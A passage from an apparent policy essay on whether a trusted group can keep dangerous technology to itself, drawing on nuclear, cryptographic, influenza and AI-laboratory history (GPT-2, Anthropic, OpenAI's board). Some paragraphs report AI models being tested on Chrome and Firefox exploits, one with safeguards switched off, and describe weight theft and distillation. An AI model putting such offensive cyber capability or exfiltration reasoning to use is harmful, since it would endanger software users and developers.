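MIRI's rule resembles the "born secret" approach of American atomic law, but MIRI could apply it only to its own staff, so anyone elsewhere who had the same idea could publish it. The institute was small, had no product to protect and did not claim to be close to AGI. Commercial advantage therefore cannot explain the policy, which makes it a fairly pure example of the argument for secrecy.

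Outside researchers could no longer find mistakes in the unpublished work, and donors had to decide whether to fund research whose results they could not see. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in them to make them the main effort. The problems were hard, and secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure. But outsiders could not easily tell whether more criticism would have helped, or whether the unpublished results had ever been dangerous to share.

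### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first withheld a major model, GPT-2, on safety grounds in 2019. GPT-2 was a language model, a program trained to predict the next word, using text from about eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue in the same style for several paragraphs, often with odd mistakes. OpenAI announced it on 14 February but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, fearing that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online, or produce spam and abuse automatically.

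The company called its decision an experiment and cited the passage in the Charter about publishing less. It released a much smaller version at once and larger ones in stages, watching for misuse between them. It first gave slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller models and later corrected them. The corrected figures are:

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
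| 14 February | Small | 124 million |
| May | Medium | 355 million |
| 20 August | Large | 774 million |
| 5 November | Full | 1.5 billion |

During the wait, OpenAI gave some outside researchers early access to the larger models. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news text that GPT-2 had written. The 355-million version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version released in August scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91, so most of the measured gain came with the August release. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for their own ideologies.

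OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but said this was not accurate enough to use alone. Suppose, for example, that 1 per cent of 10,000 articles come from the model and that the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of human writing. It will flag 95 of the 100 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones, so about five out of six flags will be wrong.

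By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the versions it had released, and it published the full model. Some AI researchers had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. Others thought it sensible to practise on a fairly weak model before a dangerous one arrived. Nine months without much misuse does not settle this dispute, because GPT-2 might never have been very dangerous, or potential abusers might not yet have learned to use it. Outsiders had also reproduced the model before OpenAI released it.

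The staged release at least let OpenAI change its mind as it learned more, which it could not have done after publishing everything in February. This is a good reason for some delay when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, but it does not establish how long the delay should be or who should decide.

### Anthropic's reason for existing

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, had worked on GPT-2, and Jack Clark, the lab's policy director, had helped explain the decision to withhold it. In 2021 they founded Anthropic with Amodei's sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. Dario Amodei later said that while at OpenAI the group had strongly believed that models would keep improving as companies used more computing power to train them, and that scale alone would not make models safe, so somebody also had to work on giving them good values.

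In March 2023, Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* that powerful AI might arrive within a decade and that nobody yet knew how to make it reliably safe. It thought some dangers might appear only in the most capable models, and some safety methods might work only on them, so safety researchers needed access to such models. Because these models cost so much to build, it argued, the researchers needed a company with large revenues or investors. Anthropic also hoped that being among the leaders would let it influence policy and the industry's habits.

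This argument would make sense without a sudden takeoff, and even if Anthropic were one of five companies to reach AGI in the same year, provided that the safest of them influenced the rest. Anthropic said it generally did not publish work that would speed up AI capabilities. It also said it had trained a first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public.

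The argument is weakest in its claim that powerful AI is coming anyway. If the claim is true, one more careful company among the leading developers may well help. But a company founded on this belief also brings powerful AI closer by building it, and its founders have a financial reason to keep believing that others would build it without them. Safety researchers might instead have studied other companies' models, though in 2021 they would have depended on those companies for access. Anthropic's founders thought the world needed another trusted developer, although they had already worked at a laboratory that called itself one.

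Mallaby remarked that every early AI laboratory began with people saying they must not destroy humanity. The argument is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch, because several founders held it when AGI seemed remote and there was nothing to sell. But if every laboratory began this way, a sincere concern for safety does not distinguish one from another.

### Four arguments for a trusted group

Szilard, Groves and Inman were in very different positions when they argued for restriction. The table compares their arguments with the laboratories' on the five premises that a case for restriction needs.

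| | Szilard, 1939 | Groves, 1945–46 | Inman, 1979–81 | AGI laboratories, 2015–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who would hold the technology** | Physicists in a few friendly countries | The United States and close allies | The NSA, for the most sensitive work | The laboratory itself |
| **Authority** | Agreement among scientists | Wartime powers, then an Act of Congress | A government agency with limited legal powers | Ownership of the models and the laboratory's own rules |
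| **Was the danger shown?** | Predicted | Shown at Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Claimed on secret evidence | Predicted |
| **1. What disaster?** | A German bomb | A hostile country with the bomb | Lost intelligence and exposed American codes | An AI that nobody can control, or one owner with too much power |
| **2. Will others build it?** | Yes, if physicists publish enough | Yes, but perhaps not for twenty years | Yes, researchers already were | Yes, probably Google |
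| **3. Can the group keep it?** | Only if every capable laboratory agrees | Yes, with ore, factories and if necessary force | Partly, through review and export limits | Perhaps long enough to make it safe |
| **4. Why this group?** | Its members opposed the Nazis | He trusted American intentions | It protected national security | It would be more careful or fairer than rivals |
| **5. Is it worth the cost?** | Yes, a delay in publishing is a small price | Yes, at $500 million a year | Yes, if the controls are narrow | Yes, if everyone shares the benefits later |

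Only Groves was talking about a weapon that had already destroyed cities. Like Szilard, the laboratories asked people to give something up because of a prediction. Szilard's prediction was right, and he and other physicists could test its central point within weeks of hearing about fission by counting the neutrons that fission released. Sutskever had no comparable measurement for how sudden a takeoff would be or how much longer a safe AI would take to build.

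The laboratories also asked for trust in their technical competence, not only in their intentions. An atomic bomb does nothing until somebody decides to use it, so Groves mainly had to argue that the United States meant well. Yudkowsky and Alexander feared a machine that would do harm whatever its makers intended. If they were right, a well-meaning laboratory could itself cause the disaster through a technical mistake, and secrecy would leave fewer outsiders able to spot the mistake.

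## Can the technology be kept inside the group?

General Groves expected the United States to keep its atomic monopoly for perhaps twenty years, and the AGI laboratories hoped to stay ahead long enough to make their systems safe. The table shows how long some other leads lasted. Its figures for current AI come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which measures how far the best downloadable models lag behind the best closed ones.

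| Technology | What the group withheld | When the group had it | When outsiders had it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Design and manufacturing methods | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| Public-key cryptography | The basic idea | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| Public-key cryptography | A working method of the RSA type | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Altered H5N1 influenza | Experimental details | By August 2011 | May and June 2012 | 9 to 10 months |
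| GPT-2 | Weights of the full model | February 2019 | August 2019 | 6 months |
| Leading AI models, overall | Weights | On release of a closed model | When an open-weight model matches it | 4 months on average (May 2026) |
| Leading AI models, cyber tasks | Weights | On release of a closed model | When an open-weight model matches it | 6 to 7 months (October 2026) |

These gaps do not all measure the same thing. In 1949 only one other government had the bomb, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model. The influenza researchers published their own results, so that row mostly shows how long officials argued about them. For current AI, the count starts when a developer releases a closed model, but the developer may have had the model for months by then. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The table also overrepresents failures, because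 it cannot include a technology that a government has kept completely secret.

### Spies

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933, joined the British bomb project in 1941 and soon offered its results to Soviet intelligence. He went to the United States with a group of British scientists in late 1943, and to Los Alamos in August 1944. In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, he gave a courier a description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American who had started work at Los Alamos at eighteen, separately told the Soviets about implosion.

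Dividing the project into compartments did not stop either spy, because both needed the secrets for their work. Vetting also failed. The Americans relied on British assurances about Fuchs, and British security officers had discounted a report that he was a communist because it came from a consul of the Nazi government. Both spies volunteered out of political conviction, so a search for debts or bribes would have found nothing.

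On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists thought their own design was better, but Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, wanted one that was known to work. They tested their own design in 1951, and it was lighter and nearly twice as powerful.

Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Raw material may have mattered about as much. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, cites the scientific head of the Soviet programme, who thought uranium captured in Germany had brought his first plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

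Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, asked what this history implied for AI. In Hatz's summary, he argues against leaving most AI safety research until just before someone builds a very powerful system, which some people propose because researchers will then know what they are dealing with. That plan would need a long lead over rivals, but even with security as good as that of Los Alamos, Ord expects the main ideas to leak about as fast as they did from the American and British projects. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving little time for safety work.

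The atomic bomb is better evidence that secrets leak than that leaks let rivals catch up quickly. Soviet intelligence had a good description of the weapon before the Americans had tested it, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to build its own, mainly because it had to find uranium and build reactors. Leaked ideas would let an AI rival catch up much faster, but only if it already had enough chips.

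### Independent discovery

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, lost its lead in public-key cryptography without any known leak. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, but he had no practical way of doing it. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the agency, found one in 1973 that was essentially the system later called RSA. His colleague Malcolm Williamson found another method the next year.

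Academics made the same discoveries soon afterwards. Ralph Merkle had the basic idea as a student at Berkeley in 1974, Diffie and Hellman published their version in 1976, and three researchers at MIT invented RSA in 1977. GCHQ's lead had lasted about six years, but it kept its own work secret for almost 28, revealing it in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

Outsiders seem to find a secret idea sooner when more of the surrounding science is public. Ord notes that before the discovery of fission, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction, about a year apart. After news of fission broke in January 1939, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each saw the possibility within about a week.

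Some ideas took longer to find, even when people were looking. A uranium bomb has to use fast neutrons, because with slow ones the heat pushes the material apart before much of it has reacted. The American project missed this for two years, until the British explained it. The Germans may never have realised it. Ord also describes how American, British and Soviet teams gave up during the war on enriching uranium with centrifuges. Small groups later got centrifuges working with fairly minor changes. The centrifuges turned out to be about 50 times more efficient than the other methods, so a government guarding its enormous wartime plants would not have been guarding the most efficient process.

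### Knowing that it can be done

Before Hiroshima, as the Franck Report noted, other governments had to consider paying for a bomb project without knowing whether it would work. Such a project is worth funding only if the value of success, multiplied by its probability, is greater than the cost. An official who gave a bomb one chance in ten would therefore need the benefit to be more than ten times the cost. After Hiroshima, success was almost certain for any country with enough industry and time.

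Most of the wartime atomic projects lacked money. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million on atomic work in the three years before it fully committed, and $1.8 billion in the three years after. The Soviet programme had about 20 scientists in 1943. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Beria in charge of a special committee with priority access to the country's resources.

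An AI company that sells its models gives rivals a similar demonstration with each launch. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasoned through problems at length before answering. The company hid most of that reasoning from users, partly to protect its lead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that, according to Epoch AI, rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. Rivals were already working on such models, so it is hard to say how much they learned from the launch of o1, but it at least showed that the approach was worth paying for.

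With GPT-2, OpenAI had published far more. Its paper gave the model's size and general design and explained how the company had collected the training text. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the model, though his version turned out to be weaker. After talking to OpenAI and others, he decided not to release it, but keeping such a model out of public hands required everyone else able to reproduce it to hold back too. Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, rebuilt the text collection, trained a model of the same size with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and published it on 22 August.

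### Designing a bomb and making one

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, began testing how much an outsider could work out from public sources. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country might be next to get the bomb. Two physicists with new doctorates and no knowledge of weapons, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, began the work. A third, Robert Selden, joined after Pipkorn left.

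The physicists could use any published source but no secret ones. To test part of a design, they described the experiment in writing, and the laboratory's weapons experts worked out the result and sent it back. They chose a plutonium implosion bomb because they thought a simpler uranium weapon would be too easy to impress anyone. By the time the experiment ended in 1967, they had spent about three person-years on a design. The laboratory judged that it would have worked, with an explosion comparable to Hiroshima's.

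The experiment assumed that the country already had plutonium. Dobson and Selden never had to shape the metal or cast the explosives, and their imaginary tests never went wrong because of a badly made part.

For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers. They concluded that much of the designers' skill was tacit, meaning that it was learned from practice and colleagues and never fully written down. Designers needed this kind of judgement to know when to trust a computer's prediction, for example. MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that later countries had often taken longer than the Manhattan Project to build a bomb, even though they knew it was possible. They suggested that if everyone stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough, the skill would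 die with the people who had it, and a later generation that wanted it back would have to reinvent much of it.

The slow programmes are weaker evidence of missing skill than they seem. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, though several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. But it also had to build reactors and a plant to extract plutonium, so lack of skill does not explain the whole delay. A better example came after MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote. Around 2000, American officials needed more of a secret warhead material code-named Fogbank, and found that the old plant was gone and few people remembered the process. Engineers took years to make it again. Their early batches failed because the modern ingredients lacked an impurity that the original makers had not known was essential.

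A country can probably get a crude bomb design from a library, but it still has to learn how to build the weapon. This is a reason to guard materials and skilled people more than papers. AI developers also learn a good deal from failed training runs, but they can put more of this experience into software than weapon builders can, and someone who downloads a finished model can use it without knowing how to train one.

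### The influenza papers

By 2011 the bird influenza H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made an altered version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund both projects. In August 2011 Fouchier's group sent its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's group sent one to *Nature*.

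American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. In December the board recommended that the journals print the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. People with a legitimate need, such as health officials watching for dangerous strains, would get the details privately. The board could not compel anyone. The journals were willing to wait, but they wanted the government to create a way to share the omitted details.

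No such system existed, and nobody managed to build one in time. Somebody would have had to decide which scientists in dozens of countries qualified, check them, and stop them from passing the details on. American export rules generally exempt research only if its authors mean to publish it openly, so sending a withheld passage to a foreign scientist might have required a licence. Countries where the virus was circulating had been supplying samples, and some already complained that they got too little in return. Reviewers and colleagues had copies of the papers, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta that September.

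In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, mostly influenza specialists, including both lead researchers. They concluded that selective sharing was impractical and favoured publishing the full papers after a further delay. In March the American board reviewed revised versions. It heard that Fouchier's altered virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, and that knowing the mutations might help officials recognise a dangerous strain in birds. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six to publish Fouchier's.

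Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained that officials had designed the meeting to produce that result. The Dutch government had meanwhile required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad. He applied under protest and received one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's work in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board had accepted the idea of a trusted group before anyone had a way to choose its members. Even if the members had been chosen well, each would have received a copy that nobody could take back. An AI developer can avoid that problem by letting vetted people use a model without giving them the weights.

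### Uranium or cipher code?

The 43 works Hatz reviews disagree about how far nuclear controls can guide AI policy. Treating chips, weights, methods and hosted access separately resolves some of the disagreement.

Of the inputs to AI, advanced chips are the most like uranium. In some ways governments could control them more easily than nuclear equipment. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) reports that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use good on the main nuclear export list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He expected the computing power used for the largest training runs to keep growing until at least 2030, which would leave only a few very rich companies and governments able to carry them out.

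But the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. A bomb, by contrast, still needs kilograms of fissile material, even though better centrifuges have made uranium easier to enrich. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less earlier. Chip controls can therefore keep outsiders from training the newest models for some time, but they do much less to keep them from obtaining models as capable as last year's. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved enough, or if developers learned to train large models across many scattered computers.

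Model weights are harder to guard than uranium in one respect, because a thief can take a perfect copy and leave the original. An inspector who weighs a plutonium store may notice that some is missing, but copying a file leaves it unchanged. Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, compares the theft of weights to the Nazis getting a duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, about a week after the company began sharing them with researchers.

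The size of a large model's weights makes them somewhat harder to steal over a network. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a closed model that large would fill 2.8 terabytes. A thief would need about two and a half days to send them over a connection of 100 million bits a second, and more than eight months if the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that. An employee could carry them out on disks much faster, so the developer would also have to control who entered the building and what they took out.

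Belfield wrote that in September 2024 no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The third level should stop most criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth is meant to withstand the most capable governments. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that keeping model weights from foreign governments would take a level of security never seen before.

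Export law is less useful for keeping the technology inside the group than it briefly seemed. In 2025 the US government created an export-control category for the weights of advanced closed models, but removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Timewell (2026), a Japanese company's column on AI.

Training methods are most like cipher code. A researcher can explain an important one over lunch or take it to a new employer without copying a file, and border inspections cannot detect it. Other researchers can find it independently, as academics did with GCHQ's discoveries. Secrecy may still delay its spread, especially if the method sounds unpromising until somebody shows that it works.

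Tech Policy Press argued in June 2026 that hosted access, in which the weights stay on the developer's computers, may be harder to control than software because the technology stays in one place while its capability spreads. Export law developed around the transfer of a particular thing to a particular recipient. Another Tech Policy Press article pointed out that the legal authorities Washington was using against Anthropic were designed for such discrete transfers and fit a continuous online service poorly.

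Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have done far worse than those on physical goods. American limits on encryption, for example, eventually gave way to foreign products and free downloads. Unlike the developer of an encryption program, the developer of a hosted AI model can still switch it off, as Anthropic did for every customer after a government order in June 2026. But the developer may struggle to withdraw the service only from those who should lose access.

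Hosted access also lets outsiders collect the model's answers and train their own system to imitate them, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. A developer can look for suspicious accounts, but the answers that are useful to honest customers are also useful for distillation.

### Telling peaceful from military use

If the trusted group is an alliance of governments, it also has to know whether outsiders are building the technology for war. This is easiest when military and civilian versions look different. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships without inspectors, because intelligence services could recognise heavy guns and armour. Nuclear plants are harder to judge from outside, but they are fairly separate from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces, so a government can admit inspectors without revealing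 much else.

Anti-satellite weapons had neither advantage. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning them in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was not a weapon. Inspections might have settled the matter, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that they could reveal too much about American space systems, and the two sides never agreed on a ban.

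AI is even more widely used than satellites, and the same model can plan a company's deliveries or an army's. An inspector would have to look closely at the system to tell the difference, and might learn a lot about the owner's business or defences. Hatz cites a more hopeful argument by Baker, who studied nuclear verification and thinks governments could make the problem manageable by focusing on chips. A count of chips could show whether a country was able to train a very large model, but not what it wanted the model for. Counting chips would therefore suit an agreement that limited all large training runs much better than one that banned only military AI.

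### What a four-month lead is worth

Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found a gap of 3.4 months in June.

These figures measure how long ago a closed model first reached the same score, and the leading models have usually improved since then. The June figure came from GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that scored 51, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

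The gap is wider in computer attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes tests of Kimi K3 that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart ran in July 2026. In one test, models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Another test used a simulated company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to break into. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got those results.

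Epoch AI's more recent estimate, from October, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. That lag depends partly on what a few Chinese companies choose to publish. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* reported in 2026 that Beijing was considering export bans on its own best models. If Beijing imposed the bans, the public would wait longer for an equivalent model, but the Chinese developers would be no further behind than before.

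Suppose the length of task a model can complete doubles every D months, and the holder is L months ahead. The holder's models can then complete tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the outsiders' models can. If both L and D are four months, the ratio is 2, so when the holder's model can do a 16-hour task, the outsiders' can do an 8-hour one. Four months later, the outsiders' model can do the 16-hour task and the holder's can do a 32-hour one. The holder's models can still do tasks twice as long, but the holder has each new ability to itself for only four months. With the same doubling time, a lead of six and a half months, as in the cyber estimate, would make the ratio about 3.

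The holder also loses its lead if it pauses development to use the time it has gained. After two months the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.4, and after four months the outsiders have caught up. If the holder spent a year making its system safe, the outsiders' models would be able to do tasks four times as long as its own could. This assumes that the outsiders keep progressing at the same speed during the pause. If they have been relying on distillation or on copying the holder's ideas, the pause would slow them down too.

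Four months is enough time for a developer to give software companies early access to a new model so that they can repair the flaws it finds, provided they can deliver the repairs quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had used security fixes for Mozilla's Firefox browser to work out attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users.

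Biological defences take longer. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast. If a new model could help someone design a comparable disease, a four-month lead would run out well before a vaccine was ready.

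## Who chooses the trusted group, and who checks it?

A lead of a few months is useful only if the people who have it use it well, and the case for restriction assumes they will use it better than a larger group would. Atomic officials, the NSA and the AGI laboratories have held their technologies long enough for outsiders to check that assumption against what these groups did, although the groups often decided how much outsiders could see.

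### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer had directed Los Alamos, written most of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main advisory committee. In November 1953 William Borden, a former aide to Congress's atomic energy committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut him off from atomic secrets. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, told Oppenheimer he could either give up his work as a consultant or defend himself at a hearing, and Oppenheimer chose the hearing.

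Nearly all the charges against Oppenheimer concerned his communist friends and relatives, whom the Army already knew about when Groves insisted on clearing him in 1943. One concerned his advice in 1949 against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. A lie he had told during the war hurt him most. His friend Haakon Chevalier had mentioned a way of passing information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months to report the approach and then gave security officers a false story.

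Three men chosen by the Commission heard the case in April and May 1954. The Commission's lawyer questioned Oppenheimer from secret files his lawyers could not read because they had no clearance. The FBI was tapping Oppenheimer's telephone and sent Strauss reports of his conversations with those lawyers. Edward Teller testified that he would rather see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better and therefore trusted more. Even Groves said he would not clear Oppenheimer under the law as he now read it.

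The board found Oppenheimer loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Commission upheld the result by four to one on 29 June, a day before his clearance would have run out anyway. Henry Smyth, who had written the official account of the bomb project, dissented. He saw no sign that Oppenheimer had ever given away a secret. In December 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the Commission had broken its own rules.

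Strauss's side had a case, because lying to security officers about an approach from Soviet agents was serious, and a junior employee who did it would probably have lost his clearance. But the charge about the hydrogen bomb showed other advisers that they could lose their access for giving unwelcome advice. Klaus Fuchs, who really was a spy, had also passed wartime vetting, so the men who ran the system were not especially good at telling who was dangerous.

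### Secrecy as protection from lawsuits

Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then the Atomic Energy Commission injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to know how quickly the body gets rid of it, so that they could set safe limits for workers. There is no record that they told any of the patients what the substance was.

In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood, writing for the Atomic Energy Commission, told staff to classify as secret any document about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton appointed in 1994, printed the order in its 1995 final report. It concluded that officials had hidden the plutonium injections to spare the government embarrassment and lawsuits, not to protect national security.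 When researchers funded by the Commission examined some of the survivors in 1973, they still did not tell the survivors why.

The committee counted nearly 4,000 government-sponsored experiments between 1944 and 1974, most of which used small amounts of radioactive tracer that probably hurt nobody. In 1947 the Commission's general manager had written that doctors should give radioactive substances only to patients who might benefit and had agreed, but the committee found that the Commission did little to tell researchers about this rule. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million in compensation for twelve people whom doctors had injected with plutonium or uranium.

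When the Commission refused to release information, outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting a bomb design or itself. The law on Restricted Data made this worse by letting the Commission decide what to release, even though it might have something to hide. Separating the two kinds of secret took nearly fifty years, a newspaper investigation and a presidential committee with access to the files.

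### What the NSA did to DES

The NSA also had to persuade people who could not see its files. In 1977 academics suspected that it had planted a weakness in DES, the American encryption standard, and the Senate committee that oversees the intelligence agencies investigated. The committee's staff interviewed both sides and wrote a classified study.

The public summary, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), largely cleared the Agency. It found that IBM had invented the cipher and made the decisions about it. The Agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had helped indirectly with the substitution tables, but had not tampered with the design. Most of the scientists the committee consulted thought DES would protect unclassified data for at least five to ten years. The committee added that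 the Agency had advised the Federal Reserve to use DES for transferring money, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had thought the cipher worthless.

Admiral Inman, the Agency's director, went further in January 1979 and called the accusation of tampering totally false. Decades later the government declassified parts of the Agency's internal history that describe the bargaining for a shorter key. Inman was right that nobody had sabotaged the mathematics, but his denial was misleading about the Agency's aims. The Senate summary was also misleading, because a reader would have taken the shorter key for technical advice.

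The history also describes a disagreement inside the Agency. Some staff feared that a good public cipher would spread to foreign governments and drug traffickers. Others, who had just learned how much the Soviet Union was overhearing on American telephone lines, thought protecting American messages mattered more. DES has a strong design but a short key, which reflects both views.

Evidence that the Agency's influence helped users came later. In 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published differential cryptanalysis, an attack that easily broke several ciphers. Against DES, however, it needed about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) messages chosen by the attacker, so trying every key remained more practical. Small changes to the substitution tables would have made DES much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained that his team had known about the attack since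 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After talking to the Agency, they had kept quiet because publishing their reasons would have taught others how to attack weaker ciphers.

For fifteen years, the features of DES that looked most suspicious had been protecting its users. That might have justified trusting the Agency when it promoted a random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST approved in 2006. Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the generator's constants could have kept a secret number that made its output easy to predict. In 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, that the Agency had deliberately weakened the standard, and NIST withdrew its support.

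The two cases looked much the same to users. The Agency had shaped both standards and explained little, so users had to guess whether it was protecting them or spying on them.

### DeepMind's attempts to bind Google

The AGI laboratories made many of their promises in public, which makes those promises easier to check. When DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, they obtained a ban on military uses of its technology and a board of outsiders to oversee safety. The board met in August 2015, at Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and achieved nothing. Anyone who knew enough about AGI to supervise DeepMind was also a possible rival. Musk, who was a board member, helped launch OpenAI to compete with DeepMind four months after the meeting.

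DeepMind's founders then spent several years negotiating for legal independence. They wanted directors with a duty to the public, and not only Google's managers, to control any powerful AI. Google was covering DeepMind's losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year and had little reason to give up what it was paying for. It ended the talks in 2021.

The ban on military work did not last either. In February 2025 Google removed a promise not to develop AI for weapons from its AI principles. Its explanation, signed by Hassabis and one other executive, said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them protect national security. Hassabis may have been right that the world had changed since 2014, but the buyer and seller of DeepMind had rewritten the condition without giving anyone else a say.

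### Who controls OpenAI?

Sutskever and Brockman's September 2017 letter to Musk and Altman, reprinted by Internal Tech Emails, shows how hard it is to choose who should control AGI, even among friends. Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI, but they pointed out that he had also insisted on being chief executive of the proposed company while saying he hated the job. They expected him to keep control as the company got closer to AGI, whatever he intended in 2017. Musk had argued that their freedom to leave protected them. They answered that a company on the way to AGI would matter much more than any individual who might leave.

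They were nearly as uneasy about Altman. They wrote that they could not fully trust his judgement because his reasons for wanting the title of chief executive kept changing. They also blamed themselves for letting the prospect of money in two or three years distract them from the question of control. Musk answered the same day that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

OpenAI later adopted a structure meant to prevent one person from taking control. A nonprofit board governed the company, and its directors owed their duty to the mission, not to investors. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave the public no examples.

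The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not keep him out. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them shortly before they were due to sell shares at a high price. Sutskever changed his mind and signed their letter. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Sutskever and Brockman had written in 2017 that leaving would be a weak threat against a company close to AGI, but when nearly everyone threatened to leave at once, the threat outweighed the board's legal power.

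The directors' silence makes it hard to say who was right. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm hired by the new board found that a breakdown in trust had caused Altman's dismissal, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, and that his conduct had not required it. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings. If the directors had strong evidence, they would have done better to show some of it to the staff, who otherwise had no reason to take their side.

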